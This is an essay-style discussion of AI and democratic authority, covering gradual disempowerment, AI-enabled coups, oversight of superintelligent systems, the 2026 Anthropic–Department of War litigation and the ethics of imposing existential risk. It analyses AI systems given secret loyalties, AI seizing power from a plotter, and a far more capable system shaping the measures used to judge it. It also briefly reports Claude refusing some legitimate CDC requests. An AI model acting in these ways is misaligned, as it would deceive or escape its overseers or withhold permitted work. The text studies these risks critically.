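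Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen without anybody intending it. They start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and they cannot run without human work. Applied to the state, their argument goes like this:

1. A government needs its citizens' taxes, their labour and their willingness to carry out its orders, which gives it reasons to look after them that do not depend on elections.
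2. As AI systems do more of the work, tax revenue comes increasingly from the profits of AI and less from wages.
3. AI systems also replace police, soldiers and officials, who could have refused an order, and help the government to head off protests.
4. Politicians come to rely on AI systems for advice on what laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is.
5. Elections continue, but the government loses less by disappointing voters, and voters find it harder to understand or contest what it does.

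This can happen without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on strict human oversight loses business to one that does not, and states fear falling behind their rivals. People also stop training for work that they expect AI to take over, so the skills may disappear early. In the grid case, parliament might still have full legal power to repeal the act long after the last engineer who could balance the network by hand had retired.

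Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing the AI companies to pay every citizen an income, would make citizens depend on the government for their living. That would give the government economic leverage over them, and because they would no longer fund it, it would also have one less reason to please them.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a government that needs its citizens less will serve them less. Kulveit and colleagues support it by pointing to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway is rich in oil and has remained a democracy, presumably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. They could correctly answer that Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, but then the evidence from oil states covers only part of the change they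 have in mind.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind are technologically deterministic because they treat society as merely receiving technology as it advances, and that the feedback in them only ever makes matters worse. Disruptive machines have provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union, China and the United States adopting AI on different terms, which makes a "global and permanent" loss of power less likely. Cremer and Kemp give an example of successful restraint. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 convention banned hostile weather modification and seems to have curbed further research.

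Jedlička's criticism casts doubt on whether the process is inevitable more than on its mechanism. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to fade. Jedlička also grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. His examples are a reason to think that people could stop the process early, but they are much weaker evidence that people could reverse it late. A democracy that waited too long would be unable to reverse it, even if its neighbours still could.

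### A coup that needs few people

Someone might also deliberately take away the power to reverse a decision. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. They observe that even dictators depend on other people to stay in power, because they need soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern. Someone plotting a coup has to allow for the chance that some of these people will refuse to cooperate. AI could remove that obstacle in three ways.

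A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems built to be loyal to him alone, leaving nobody to refuse his orders. A person with access to a system during its development could also give it a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. The system might then serve the government well for years before acting for the plotter. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable systems to themselves, leaving their opponents with nothing comparable. According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and established democracies are also at risk.

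The most awkward case for the authority of a vote is autocratisation, which *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) lists as a case where elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Such a leader could begin lawfully. To save money, parliament might approve AI systems for the ministries that take instructions from the executive. Officials who might have leaked a document or obeyed a court order over a minister's objection then retire, and nobody replaces them. When the leader later ignores a court ruling, the people who would have enforced it are gone, and a majority has supported every step up to that point.

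The argument shows that a traditional obstacle to coups would disappear if AI became this capable and this obedient, but not how likely anyone is to attempt one. AI may also not be this obedient. A commenter in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that somebody who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and cannot easily use humans to keep it in check at the same time, which would make it very easy for the systems to take power for themselves. That would hurt the plotter without returning power to the voters.

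Much depends on how a government buys and runs its AI systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, rules against misuse, shared access to the most advanced models, and several independent suppliers for critical systems. A grid act that gave the whole contract to one supplier would therefore carry political as well as technical risk.

### When the overseers cannot judge

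Even if nobody is plotting and human officials keep their jobs, voters can reverse a bad decision only if somebody can tell that it is going badly. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed somebody can, because those who govern and those who oversee them have had roughly comparable minds. To see what happens without that assumption, he imagines giving a superintelligent system a role in government under favorable conditions: its mandate covers one limited area, people can override it, its authority lapses unless they renew it, and it at least tries to do its job. He argues that this arrangement has structural failures in legitimacy, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience, but not in his other two requirements, accountability and openness to correction.

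Rost's more original claim is that safeguards which normally fail separately would fail together. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, other checks may still hold, because it has to answer to a legislative committee and politicians can replace its governor. Suppose three such checks each miss one serious fault in ten. If they work independently, all three miss the same fault only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But if all three depend on people being able to judge for themselves whether the system has performed well, they all fail when people can't, and the figure is closer to one in ten. Rost thinks this happens when a system is far more capable than its overseers. Periodic renewal would then protect nobody, because legislators would be renewing something they could not assess. He also expects them to vote democratically to widen the system's mandate each time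 it does well.

Rost may have fixed the result in advance by defining a system that people cannot evaluate and then failing it for that reason. He replies that existing institutions meet his requirements to varying degrees. Central banks largely satisfy accountability, for example, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that the tests can be passed, but not that any far more capable system could pass them. Rost partly accepts the point when he says that some failures may reveal a limitation of the theory rather than a problem with the arrangement.

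Rost's argument also matters less where results are easy to check. City residents can tell whether the lights stayed on without following the AI's reasoning. He worries that a much more capable system could shape the measures people use to judge it. That would be hard with blackouts and much easier with something like long-run economic stability. He suggests confining such systems to areas where people can judge them by outcomes. He also distinguishes reasoning that is hidden only because people lack good tools, which better tools would reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access.

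The defender's best answer to all these worries is to make reversal part of the original decision. Parliament can set an expiry date, keep a trained human crew, use several suppliers and begin with one region. Rost's historical example is the Roman dictator, who received full authority in an emergency for at most six months, and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, finished the job in sixteen days and resigned. But other Romans could hold him to their expectations, and Rome could manage without a dictator. An expiry date on the grid act is of little use if letting the act expire would cause a blackout. A defender who thinks a decision must not destroy the source of its own authority then has reason, on his own principles, to deny that the original vote still settles the matter.

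### Existential risk as a reason against democracy

Porter and Gibbons have a more radical doubt, which would apply even to a democracy in full working order. They use Rawls's original position, an imagined meeting at which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be or in which generation they will live. Rawls thought that these people would insist on equal political liberty, including an equal vote. Porter and Gibbons argue that they have reason not to:

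1. They would care greatly about existential risk, meaning the risk of a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's ability to live by a sense of justice and pursue a good life.
2. Ignorance, irrationality and short-term thinking impair democratic decisions.
3. Some liberal but non-democratic system might suffer less from these faults.
4. It is therefore doubtful whether democracy always keeps existential risk as low as possible.
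5. So they have a reason to permit experiments with other systems instead of requiring democracy.

The second premise has a good deal of support. One vote almost never decides an election, so the effort of studying policy outweighs what a voter can expect to gain from it. Politicians gain from providing benefits that people can see now, and can leave the burdens to people too young to punish them. These problems seem especially likely with AI risks, which take some grasp of computer science and decision theory to understand. Porter and Gibbons also reject the hope, based on the Condorcet theorem, that a large electorate corrects its members' errors, because they doubt that most voters do better than chance on such questions.

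They claim only that there is a significant reason against requiring democracy, which other considerations might outweigh, and they set aside Rawls's argument that equal political liberty supports citizens' self-respect. They would keep freedom of conscience and the other liberal rights, and would allow unequal political power only where it benefits those who have less of it. They compare this inequality to judicial review, which gives judges a power that other citizens lack without implying that those citizens are morally inferior.

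Even so, the step from 4 to 5 is less secure than it looks. For almost any right, one can doubt that respecting it always keeps existential risk as low as possible. Free publication may help somebody build a weapon, and free movement may spread a disease. Porter and Gibbons accept that their reasoning might count against other requirements of justice too. But a doubt that applies to so many rights is not a very strong reason to reject any one of them until somebody shows that a particular alternative would do better.

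To show why the mere possibility matters, they describe a man who must bet on several races and sees a colt limp past with three legs in casts. He has reason not to back it every time, even though he has not inspected the other horses. But researchers have spent decades examining democracy in practice, while most other systems of government have never been tried, so nobody has been able to document their faults.

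The larger difficulty is that somebody must be able to end an experiment. Citizens who have given up the vote may not get it back, particularly if their new rulers control AI of the kind that Davidson and colleagues describe. Porter and Gibbons count a permanent oppressive regime as an existential catastrophe, so an experiment that made one more likely would fail by their own standard. They leave open how long experiments should run and what would count as success. The results also could not be conclusive because, as they admit, nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to find out which government handles it best.

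### Would another procedure do better?

One candidate is epistocracy, which gives more political power to people who know more. It might well reduce voters' ignorance, but somebody would have to decide what counts as knowing about catastrophic risk, and Cremer and Kemp show how much judgement that takes. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, the most influential one among researchers on existential risk. Its original definition of existential catastrophe includes both extinction in a nuclear war and a fair, sustainable society that lasts a billion years without major technological progress. A panel of experts who shared that view might approve a dangerous AI system because they thought rejecting it would be catastrophic too. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct, but they argue that it is risky to rely on one such view alone when experts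 disagree strongly about AI. Porter and Gibbons cite the best-known estimate, the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of one in six for an existential catastrophe within a century, but Cremer and Kemp say it is unclear how anyone could check its accuracy.

Lottocracy, in which citizens chosen by lot make decisions, is more promising. Members don't have to win elections, so they can think beyond the next one, and they have time to question experts. Porter and Gibbons classify it as non-democratic because they reserve "democracy" for systems with equal and universal suffrage. *Democratic AI is Possible* treats bodies chosen by lot as democratic, and an equal chance of selection does seem to treat people as equals. Porter and Gibbons suspect that, of the reforms they discuss, randomly chosen legislative bodies would do the most to counteract ignorance and irrationality, though they think a body that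 screened out the most ignorant candidates might do even better.

If a parliament gave all its power to such a body, voters could not dismiss its unelected members. Parliament could instead keep the power to pass and repeal the grid act, and let a panel chosen by lot decide each autumn whether the published failure rate is low enough for the AI to run through the winter. Some of the panel's seats could go to residents of the neighbouring country.

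## Does an elected government's authority settle how its military may use AI?

The grid act is invented, but a real dispute in 2026 raised the same question of what a government's authority settles. It was between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Both appealed to democracy.

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI decides by itself to kill. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for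 all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted some military uses of Claude, and the company's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But he argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without a human decision, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told him that these concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let him compel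 Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told all companies that do business with the military to end any commercial dealings with the company, even those unrelated to defence. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

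People who took sides often treated three questions as one: who may decide how the military uses AI, whether a supplier may decline to take part, and whether the use is right.

### The case for leaving it to elected leaders

Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, argues that elected governments should decide how their militaries use AI. According to Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, he wants such decisions to stay "in the hands of the people", and says that a defence company that goes beyond what legislators and elected leaders have laid down wants a "corporatocracy". Hegseth drew the same contrast when he wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the destiny of the armed forces. Altman has also said that the government should make the key decisions about society.

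This is the general argument for democratic authority applied to war: voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Luckey adds that even a harmless-looking term such as "you cannot target innocent civilians" leaves somebody to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who supports AI regulation and took Anthropic's side, reports this point fairly before criticising it. Suppose the military uses Claude to sort a foreign militia's phone calls, and thousands of Americans turn out to be on the line. Somebody has to decide whether this is mass surveillance of Americans. If the limit is in a statute, judges interpret it and Congress can amend it, whereas a company that wrote the limit itself has a say in what it means.

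Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, described a December 2025 meeting in a declaration to Lin's court. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing incoming missiles might then have to wait for the company to answer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, although Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond the two limits, and the offer of exceptions was a concession. But a company that grants exceptions on request has to decide on each one, which leaves it with more decisions to make than a flat ban would.

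The technology writer Ben Thompson offered a harsher argument, which Wiblin also reports. Amodei has compared advances in AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson reasons that if Amodei is right, AI companies are building a power that could rival the military's, and no government will tolerate that. He concludes that Anthropic had to accept a subservient position or expect the state to try to destroy it. Wiblin replies that Thompson may be right about how powerful people behave, but that he moves from predicting the behaviour to accepting it. Wiblin also doubts that fear of private power explains the government's treatment of Anthropic. A government with that fear would presumably have acted against the whole industry, but this one was signing contracts with Anthropic's rivals.

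### Declining to supply

Wiblin's main answer to Luckey is that refusing to work on something is different from governing. Anthropic refused to provide Claude for autonomous weapons but did not claim that the United States may not have them. In his public statement of February 26, Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. So the two sides agreed more about who may decide than their language suggests. Wiblin thinks that a state that claims the right to make people accept its offers resembles China or North Korea more than a democracy.

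Luckey could answer that Anthropic wanted to sell Claude and keep some say in how the buyer used it, which is different from simply refusing to sell. A printer who won't print a party's leaflets is exercising his conscience, but he isn't if he prints them and then tells the party which streets to deliver them to. This distinction is fair, and Thayer (2026) relies on it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a mission-critical vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

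Still, the party can read the printer's terms and go elsewhere. The department had used Claude under these limits and, in July 2025, had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. A contractual limit binds a government because the government agreed to it, with whatever democratic authority it has. OpenAI's agreement also contains conditions, and Wiblin says the department accepted from OpenAI the same termination conditions it had called intolerable from Anthropic a month earlier.

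Whether a refusal amounts to governing depends largely on how easily the buyer can replace the supplier. If only one company in the country could build a model good enough for air defence and it refused, no one else could supply the military, and Pettit's complaint about unaccountable power would apply to that company. Hegseth's remark about other vendors suggests that Anthropic was not in this position, and OpenAI and xAI both reached agreements with the department. But if every capable developer kept the same two limits, the companies would together be setting military policy, even if unintentionally. Luckey has this danger in mind when he recalls that Google left Project Maven, a programme for analysing drone footage, in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. The state would still have remedies, such as building its own model or passing a law, though both take time.

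Luckey also applies his principle to sales, saying that he will follow the government "in all cases" on whom he can and cannot sell to. This is uncontroversial if he means only that companies must obey export bans. But if he means that a company may never turn down a customer the government approves, then an arms maker that declines to supply a friendly dictator is betraying democracy, which is hard to believe.

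Wiblin concedes that the department could reasonably have ended the contract and found a supplier that was easier to work with. Thayer accepts that Anthropic could walk away, so the more careful people on each side disagree less than one would expect, but they still differ over the penalty. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it in alarm after the February orders. The company told the court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and a company that risks losing that much by refusing has little freedom to refuse.

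### What the courts decided

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Lin heard the challenge to the February orders and to the designation made under a 2010 military procurement law. That law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and struck them down on August 27. By then the government had backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the military had installed it. Undisputed evidence showed that the company can't alter a deployed model, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The government's remaining justification was that it had lost trust in Anthropic, which Lin traced to the company's public criticism. She held that punishing a company for such criticism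 violates the constitutional protection of free speech, that Anthropic should have had a hearing first, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the 2010 law.

The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label* reports that Lin left the department free to change suppliers, and that it was already planning to finish removing Anthropic's products by September 30. She did not hold that Anthropic was right about autonomous weapons or that the government had to accept its terms. But her reasoning complicates the appeal to democracy because, following the Supreme Court, she treated speech on public matters as the essence of self-government. On that view, Amodei was taking part in the democratic process when he argued with elected leaders in the newspapers.

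The other case went to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges declined to suspend this designation while they considered the case. They thought a contained financial risk to one company was a smaller harm than having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, described the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether the Act's definition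 of a supply chain risk covers Anthropic.

The courts conflict partly because of how the statutes are worded. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the 2018 Act covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile. Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models did not matter to the majority either, because Claude's training could constrain operations without anyone accessing the model. The department skipped procedures that the Act requires, but the majority considered the error harmless.

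The judges also disagreed about why the department acted. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the department designated Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Lin pointed to the timing, since nobody in the government had called the company a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the orders came the day after Amodei's statement. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael was still emailing Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." It is hard to see why he would want a deal with a company he believed might sabotage him.

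Katsas's point about training is still a good reason not to treat the lack of a back door as settling the safety question. A model can refuse a request without its developer doing anything. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix this. But the point supports the department's position less than it seems to, because the two limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. If the company had deleted them in February and handed over the same model, that model would have been just as likely to refuse a request in the middle of an operation. Other developers' models are unpredictable too. Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg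 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will take the case, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

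Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic is still a supply chain risk because it forbids the use of Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. These restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court record.

Both courts mainly considered what the government may do to a supplier that declines its terms. The D.C. Circuit came somewhat closer to addressing who may decide, since Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. But he was assigning that task to a cabinet secretary rather than to judges, and a secretary can balance the risks badly without exceeding his powers. Neither court ruled on whether AI should be used to kill without a human decision or to watch a whole population.

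### Is a lawful use an acceptable one?

The phrase "all lawful uses" commits the military to obeying the law, but it would settle the moral question only if every lawful use were acceptable, which hardly anyone believes. The department's defenders don't have to believe it either, because they can say that the law sets the outer limit and that elected leaders and the officers who answer to them must use their judgement within it. That reasonably explains who decides, but it doesn't ensure that they will decide well.

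The gap between lawful and acceptable is likely to be widest where the law is older than the technology. Suppose the law allows an agency to buy records of where people's phones have been. Fifty analysts who each read 40 files a day would need about 465 years to read one file on each of 340 million Americans. Congress has no reason to forbid a search that nobody could carry out. An AI system that reads a million files an hour could finish in about two weeks while following the same rules as the analysts.

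A company that declines to help with the search takes no authority from Congress, which can still authorise the search, forbid it or pay somebody else to do it. This answers the objection that Congress should change the law and that a company shouldn't legislate by contract in the meantime, although slow lawmaking certainly doesn't transfer Congress's authority to Anthropic. Wiblin adds that a far-sighted secretary of defence might welcome contractual limits because they would restrain a less scrupulous successor. But they would be a weak restraint and wouldn't last as long as a statute, since the successor could sign with another supplier and the company might drop the limits if the contract were large enough.

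Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans who favoured letting AI companies limit the military's use of their tools outnumbered those who wanted the military to use them as it wished by almost two to one. He asks whether it is so democratic to deny people what they want. The poll weakens officials' claim to speak for the American people against Anthropic, but it doesn't give Anthropic any authority. Its question was also general, and respondents may not have considered Luckey's hard cases. Public opinion also doesn't affect how reliable Claude is.

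Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is mostly about reliability, whereas some people think a machine should never decide to kill, however well it works. An election can't settle whether a weapon is reliable, but evidence could. If independent trials showed that Claude chose wrong targets less often than soldiers do, his stated objection would lose most of its force. Better performance would not weaken the objection to mass surveillance in the same way, because a system that tracks a whole population without mistakes is more dangerous than one that keeps losing track of people. Testing could still address his worry that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended.

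## How much risk may be imposed on people who have not agreed to it?

A government that knew exactly how often a weapon would hit the wrong people would still have to decide how high a risk of being hit it may impose on them. Parliament faces the same question about the grid's neighbours, and if the gravest forecasts about AI are right, the question applies to everyone alive.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close family members. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of ending in a crash that kills everyone in the car. Anyone sane would decline. Häggström thinks that companies releasing ever more capable AI models are in the driver's position, because a model might take control from humans and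 perhaps kill them all.

He thinks three differences between the cases count against the companies. Nobody has a reliable figure for the AI risk, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver at least asked. He seems right that the asking counts against them. It is less clear that the higher stakes do, because the taxi case depends heavily on the passengers gaining so little. If one of them were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, the family might well tell the driver to jump.

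A good outcome doesn't show that a risk was acceptable beforehand. Häggström's example was the release of GPT-5, which was still to come when he wrote and has since gone ahead without ending the world. He makes a similar point about the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but the report on their work still called further research "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people who went ahead with the test didn't know that.

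### Why one refusal would stop everything

A patient who understands an operation may refuse it, and her refusal stops only her own operation. If a household refuses the grid AI, either it bears the risk anyway or the whole country does without the system.

If everyone had a veto, almost nothing would go ahead. Suppose a project affects a town of 10,000 people, each of whom is independently 99.9% likely to agree. The chance that all agree is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. But according to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, anything less than a veto is not really informed consent, because people cannot opt out.

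A universal veto also favours whatever already exists. The old grid may fail more often than one run by the AI would, and the people its blackouts endanger never agreed to keep it. If they vetoed the old grid and their neighbours vetoed the new one, the country would have no electricity.

### What collective consent would take

Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't suit engineering projects on this scale, but he thinks companies still need democratically legitimate consent from the population as a whole, partly because even a safe version of their plans would upend the labour market and transform every part of society. Such consent would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and voters who know the subject well, neither of which he saw in August 2025.

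Consent to the risks of AI is hard to establish through elections, because they bundle AI with other issues such as taxes and hospitals. Suppose 60% of voters oppose releasing a system, but two-thirds of those opponents care more about taxes and vote for the party that would release it. That party could win 80% of the vote, but the result would not show consent to the release. A referendum would avoid the bundling, but voters would still need some idea of how large the risk is.

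*Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) asks what level of existential risk, if any, a society should accept for advanced AI. It recommends deliberative polls, in which citizens learn about a question and discuss it before answering. AI would help to summarise their views, which creates a conflict of interest if the AI comes from a company whose product is under discussion. Citizens' answers would also vary. If the median citizen would tolerate a risk of at most one in 10,000, up to half of the group would tolerate only a smaller risk.

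Collective consent therefore can't do everything that a patient's consent does. A patient accepts a risk for herself, but a majority also accepts it for a minority that can't opt out. Häggström wants something closer to authorisation. Christiano and Estlund explain why people who lose a vote may have to accept the result, but neither says how great a risk of death the winners may impose on them.

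### The Faust parameter

One way to put a number on acceptable risk is to ask people how much they would accept. In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe she would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admits that his own might be as high as 2%.

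Some readers took this figure for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. *Why am I not terrified of AI?* gives that estimate separately, although he again chooses about 2%, this time as the probability that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. He thinks the race is about as likely, or perhaps more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity.

Häggström uses the parameter more broadly, for the highest extinction risk at which someone would let AI development continue. He says only that his own is far below the present risk, which he puts in the double-digit percentages. He reports that Amodei estimated the risk at 10 to 25% in 2023. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model, and he doesn't think they can show this with current safety tests.

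The Faust parameter makes people state openly how much risk they would accept, but it remains a personal preference. Aaronson is entitled to risk his own life to find out why anything exists, but the same gamble would also risk the life of a farmer who has not agreed to it and would rather see her grandchildren grow up.

Aaronson had in mind a single 2% risk, with all the answers as the reward. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately, because if 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude or Gemini. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of survival would be about 82% after ten releases (0.98^10) and about 49% after 35. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of at most about one in 1,700.

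The risks from real releases are unlikely to be independent. If the danger depends on one unknown fact about how such models work, the early releases may show whether later ones are safe, and the total risk may stay near 2%. But if each model is much more capable than the last, surviving earlier releases is weaker evidence that the next one is safe. Either way, a limit on each release doesn't limit the total risk unless somebody adds up the risks across all the companies.

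### Eight thousand deaths on paper

Much smaller risks can look unacceptable once one counts the lives at stake. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he won't condemn the release on this calculation alone, because it multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss. Blaise Pascal argued similarly that even a slim chance of infinite happiness makes belief in God worthwhile. By the same logic, a stranger could get your wallet by promising a large enough reward tomorrow, however unlikely he was to return.

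The difficulty is worst when the calculation includes future people. With Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 future lives, a risk of 10^-30 would mean 10^28 deaths in expectation. Häggström thinks that even crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, so the method would rule out leaving the house. For the 8 billion people now alive, the same risk is far less than a trillionth of one expected death. The method therefore seems much more sensible when it counts only existing people, and Häggström regards bringing in future generations as an impractical detour when AI might kill everyone by 2030.

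Ignoring every catastrophic risk as small as one in a million could allow a large total risk. If people ignored a million independent risks of that size, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

Another reason to hesitate over the figure of 8,000 is that 8,000 deaths is not a possible outcome, since either everyone dies or nobody does. Whether this matters depends on whether morality is about totals or about what each person could object to.

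### Prospects beforehand, complaints afterwards

According to contractualism, the moral theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action is wrong if every principle that permits it could reasonably be rejected by someone. People may object only on their own behalf, so the slight discomforts of ten million people never add up to outweigh one person's death. This makes the theory attractive to people who worry about majorities imposing risks on a few. But contractualists disagree about when to consider people's objections.

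*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) uses a case about air travel to explain the disagreement between *ex ante* and *ex post* contractualists. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being severely injured by falling debris. *Ex ante* contractualists judge the case by each person's prospects beforehand. A one-in-a-million risk is a smaller burden than giving up air travel would be for those who want it, so they conclude that flying is permissible. *Ex post* contractualists judge it by the complaints of the people the debris will hit. About ten people will be injured, and one of them, an Amish farmer named Jeb, will lose an arm. Losing an arm is worse than having to take the train, so they conclude that flying is wrong unless somebody can answer Jeb's complaint.

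Endörfer defends the ex post view and thinks compensation makes it less strict than it looks. If Jeb is sure to get $500,000 for losing his arm, and that sum would fully make up for the injury, he can't reasonably reject air travel. The ex ante view gives no grounds to require this payment. A one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents, so the airlines could give everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance and owe Jeb nothing when he loses his arm. Endörfer finds this callous. An ex ante contractualist might reply that cautious people would want guaranteed compensation for an injury, but Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger advance payment would satisfy them too.

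Compensation can make up for a blackout that spoils food or closes shops, but not for death. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

### When everyone dies or nobody does

Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and otherwise provides better medicines. On the ex ante view, if the medicines lower each person's chance of dying by more than one in a million, everyone's prospects improve and nobody has grounds to object. A person who gains nothing from the medicines has only a tiny complaint, because the added risk to them is so small.

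This leniency becomes alarming at higher risks. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of causing catastrophe and is otherwise certain to cure one patient who will die without it. She faces certain death if the system is banned, while everyone else faces a 2% risk of death if it is released. If people can object only one at a time, her complaint is the strongest, so the strict ex ante view favours release, even though the expected toll is 160 million deaths to save one person. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) raises a milder version of this objection. A lottery will select 800 of 8 million New Yorkers to die, and a rescuer can save either them or one Californian named Ted. Ex ante, Ted faces certain death and each New Yorker only a one-in-10,000 risk, so the rescuer should save Ted, which is hard to believe.

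The ex post view is stricter when people face separate risks. If 8 billion people each had their own one-in-a-million chance of dying, about 8,000 would die, and their complaints would rule out imposing the risk for any benefit smaller than saving lives. But when everyone shares a single one-in-a-million risk, almost certainly nobody will die. Endörfer says that a harm is foreseeable when each of n people has roughly a 1/n chance of suffering it, and that this makes it nearly certain to happen to at least one person. These two tests give different results for a shared catastrophe. The harm is foreseeable by the first test, because one in a million is far more than one in 8 billion. It isn't foreseeable by the test of near-certainty, because the chance that anybody dies is still only one in a million, and Endörfer allows ex post contractualists to discount complaints about unforeseeable harms.

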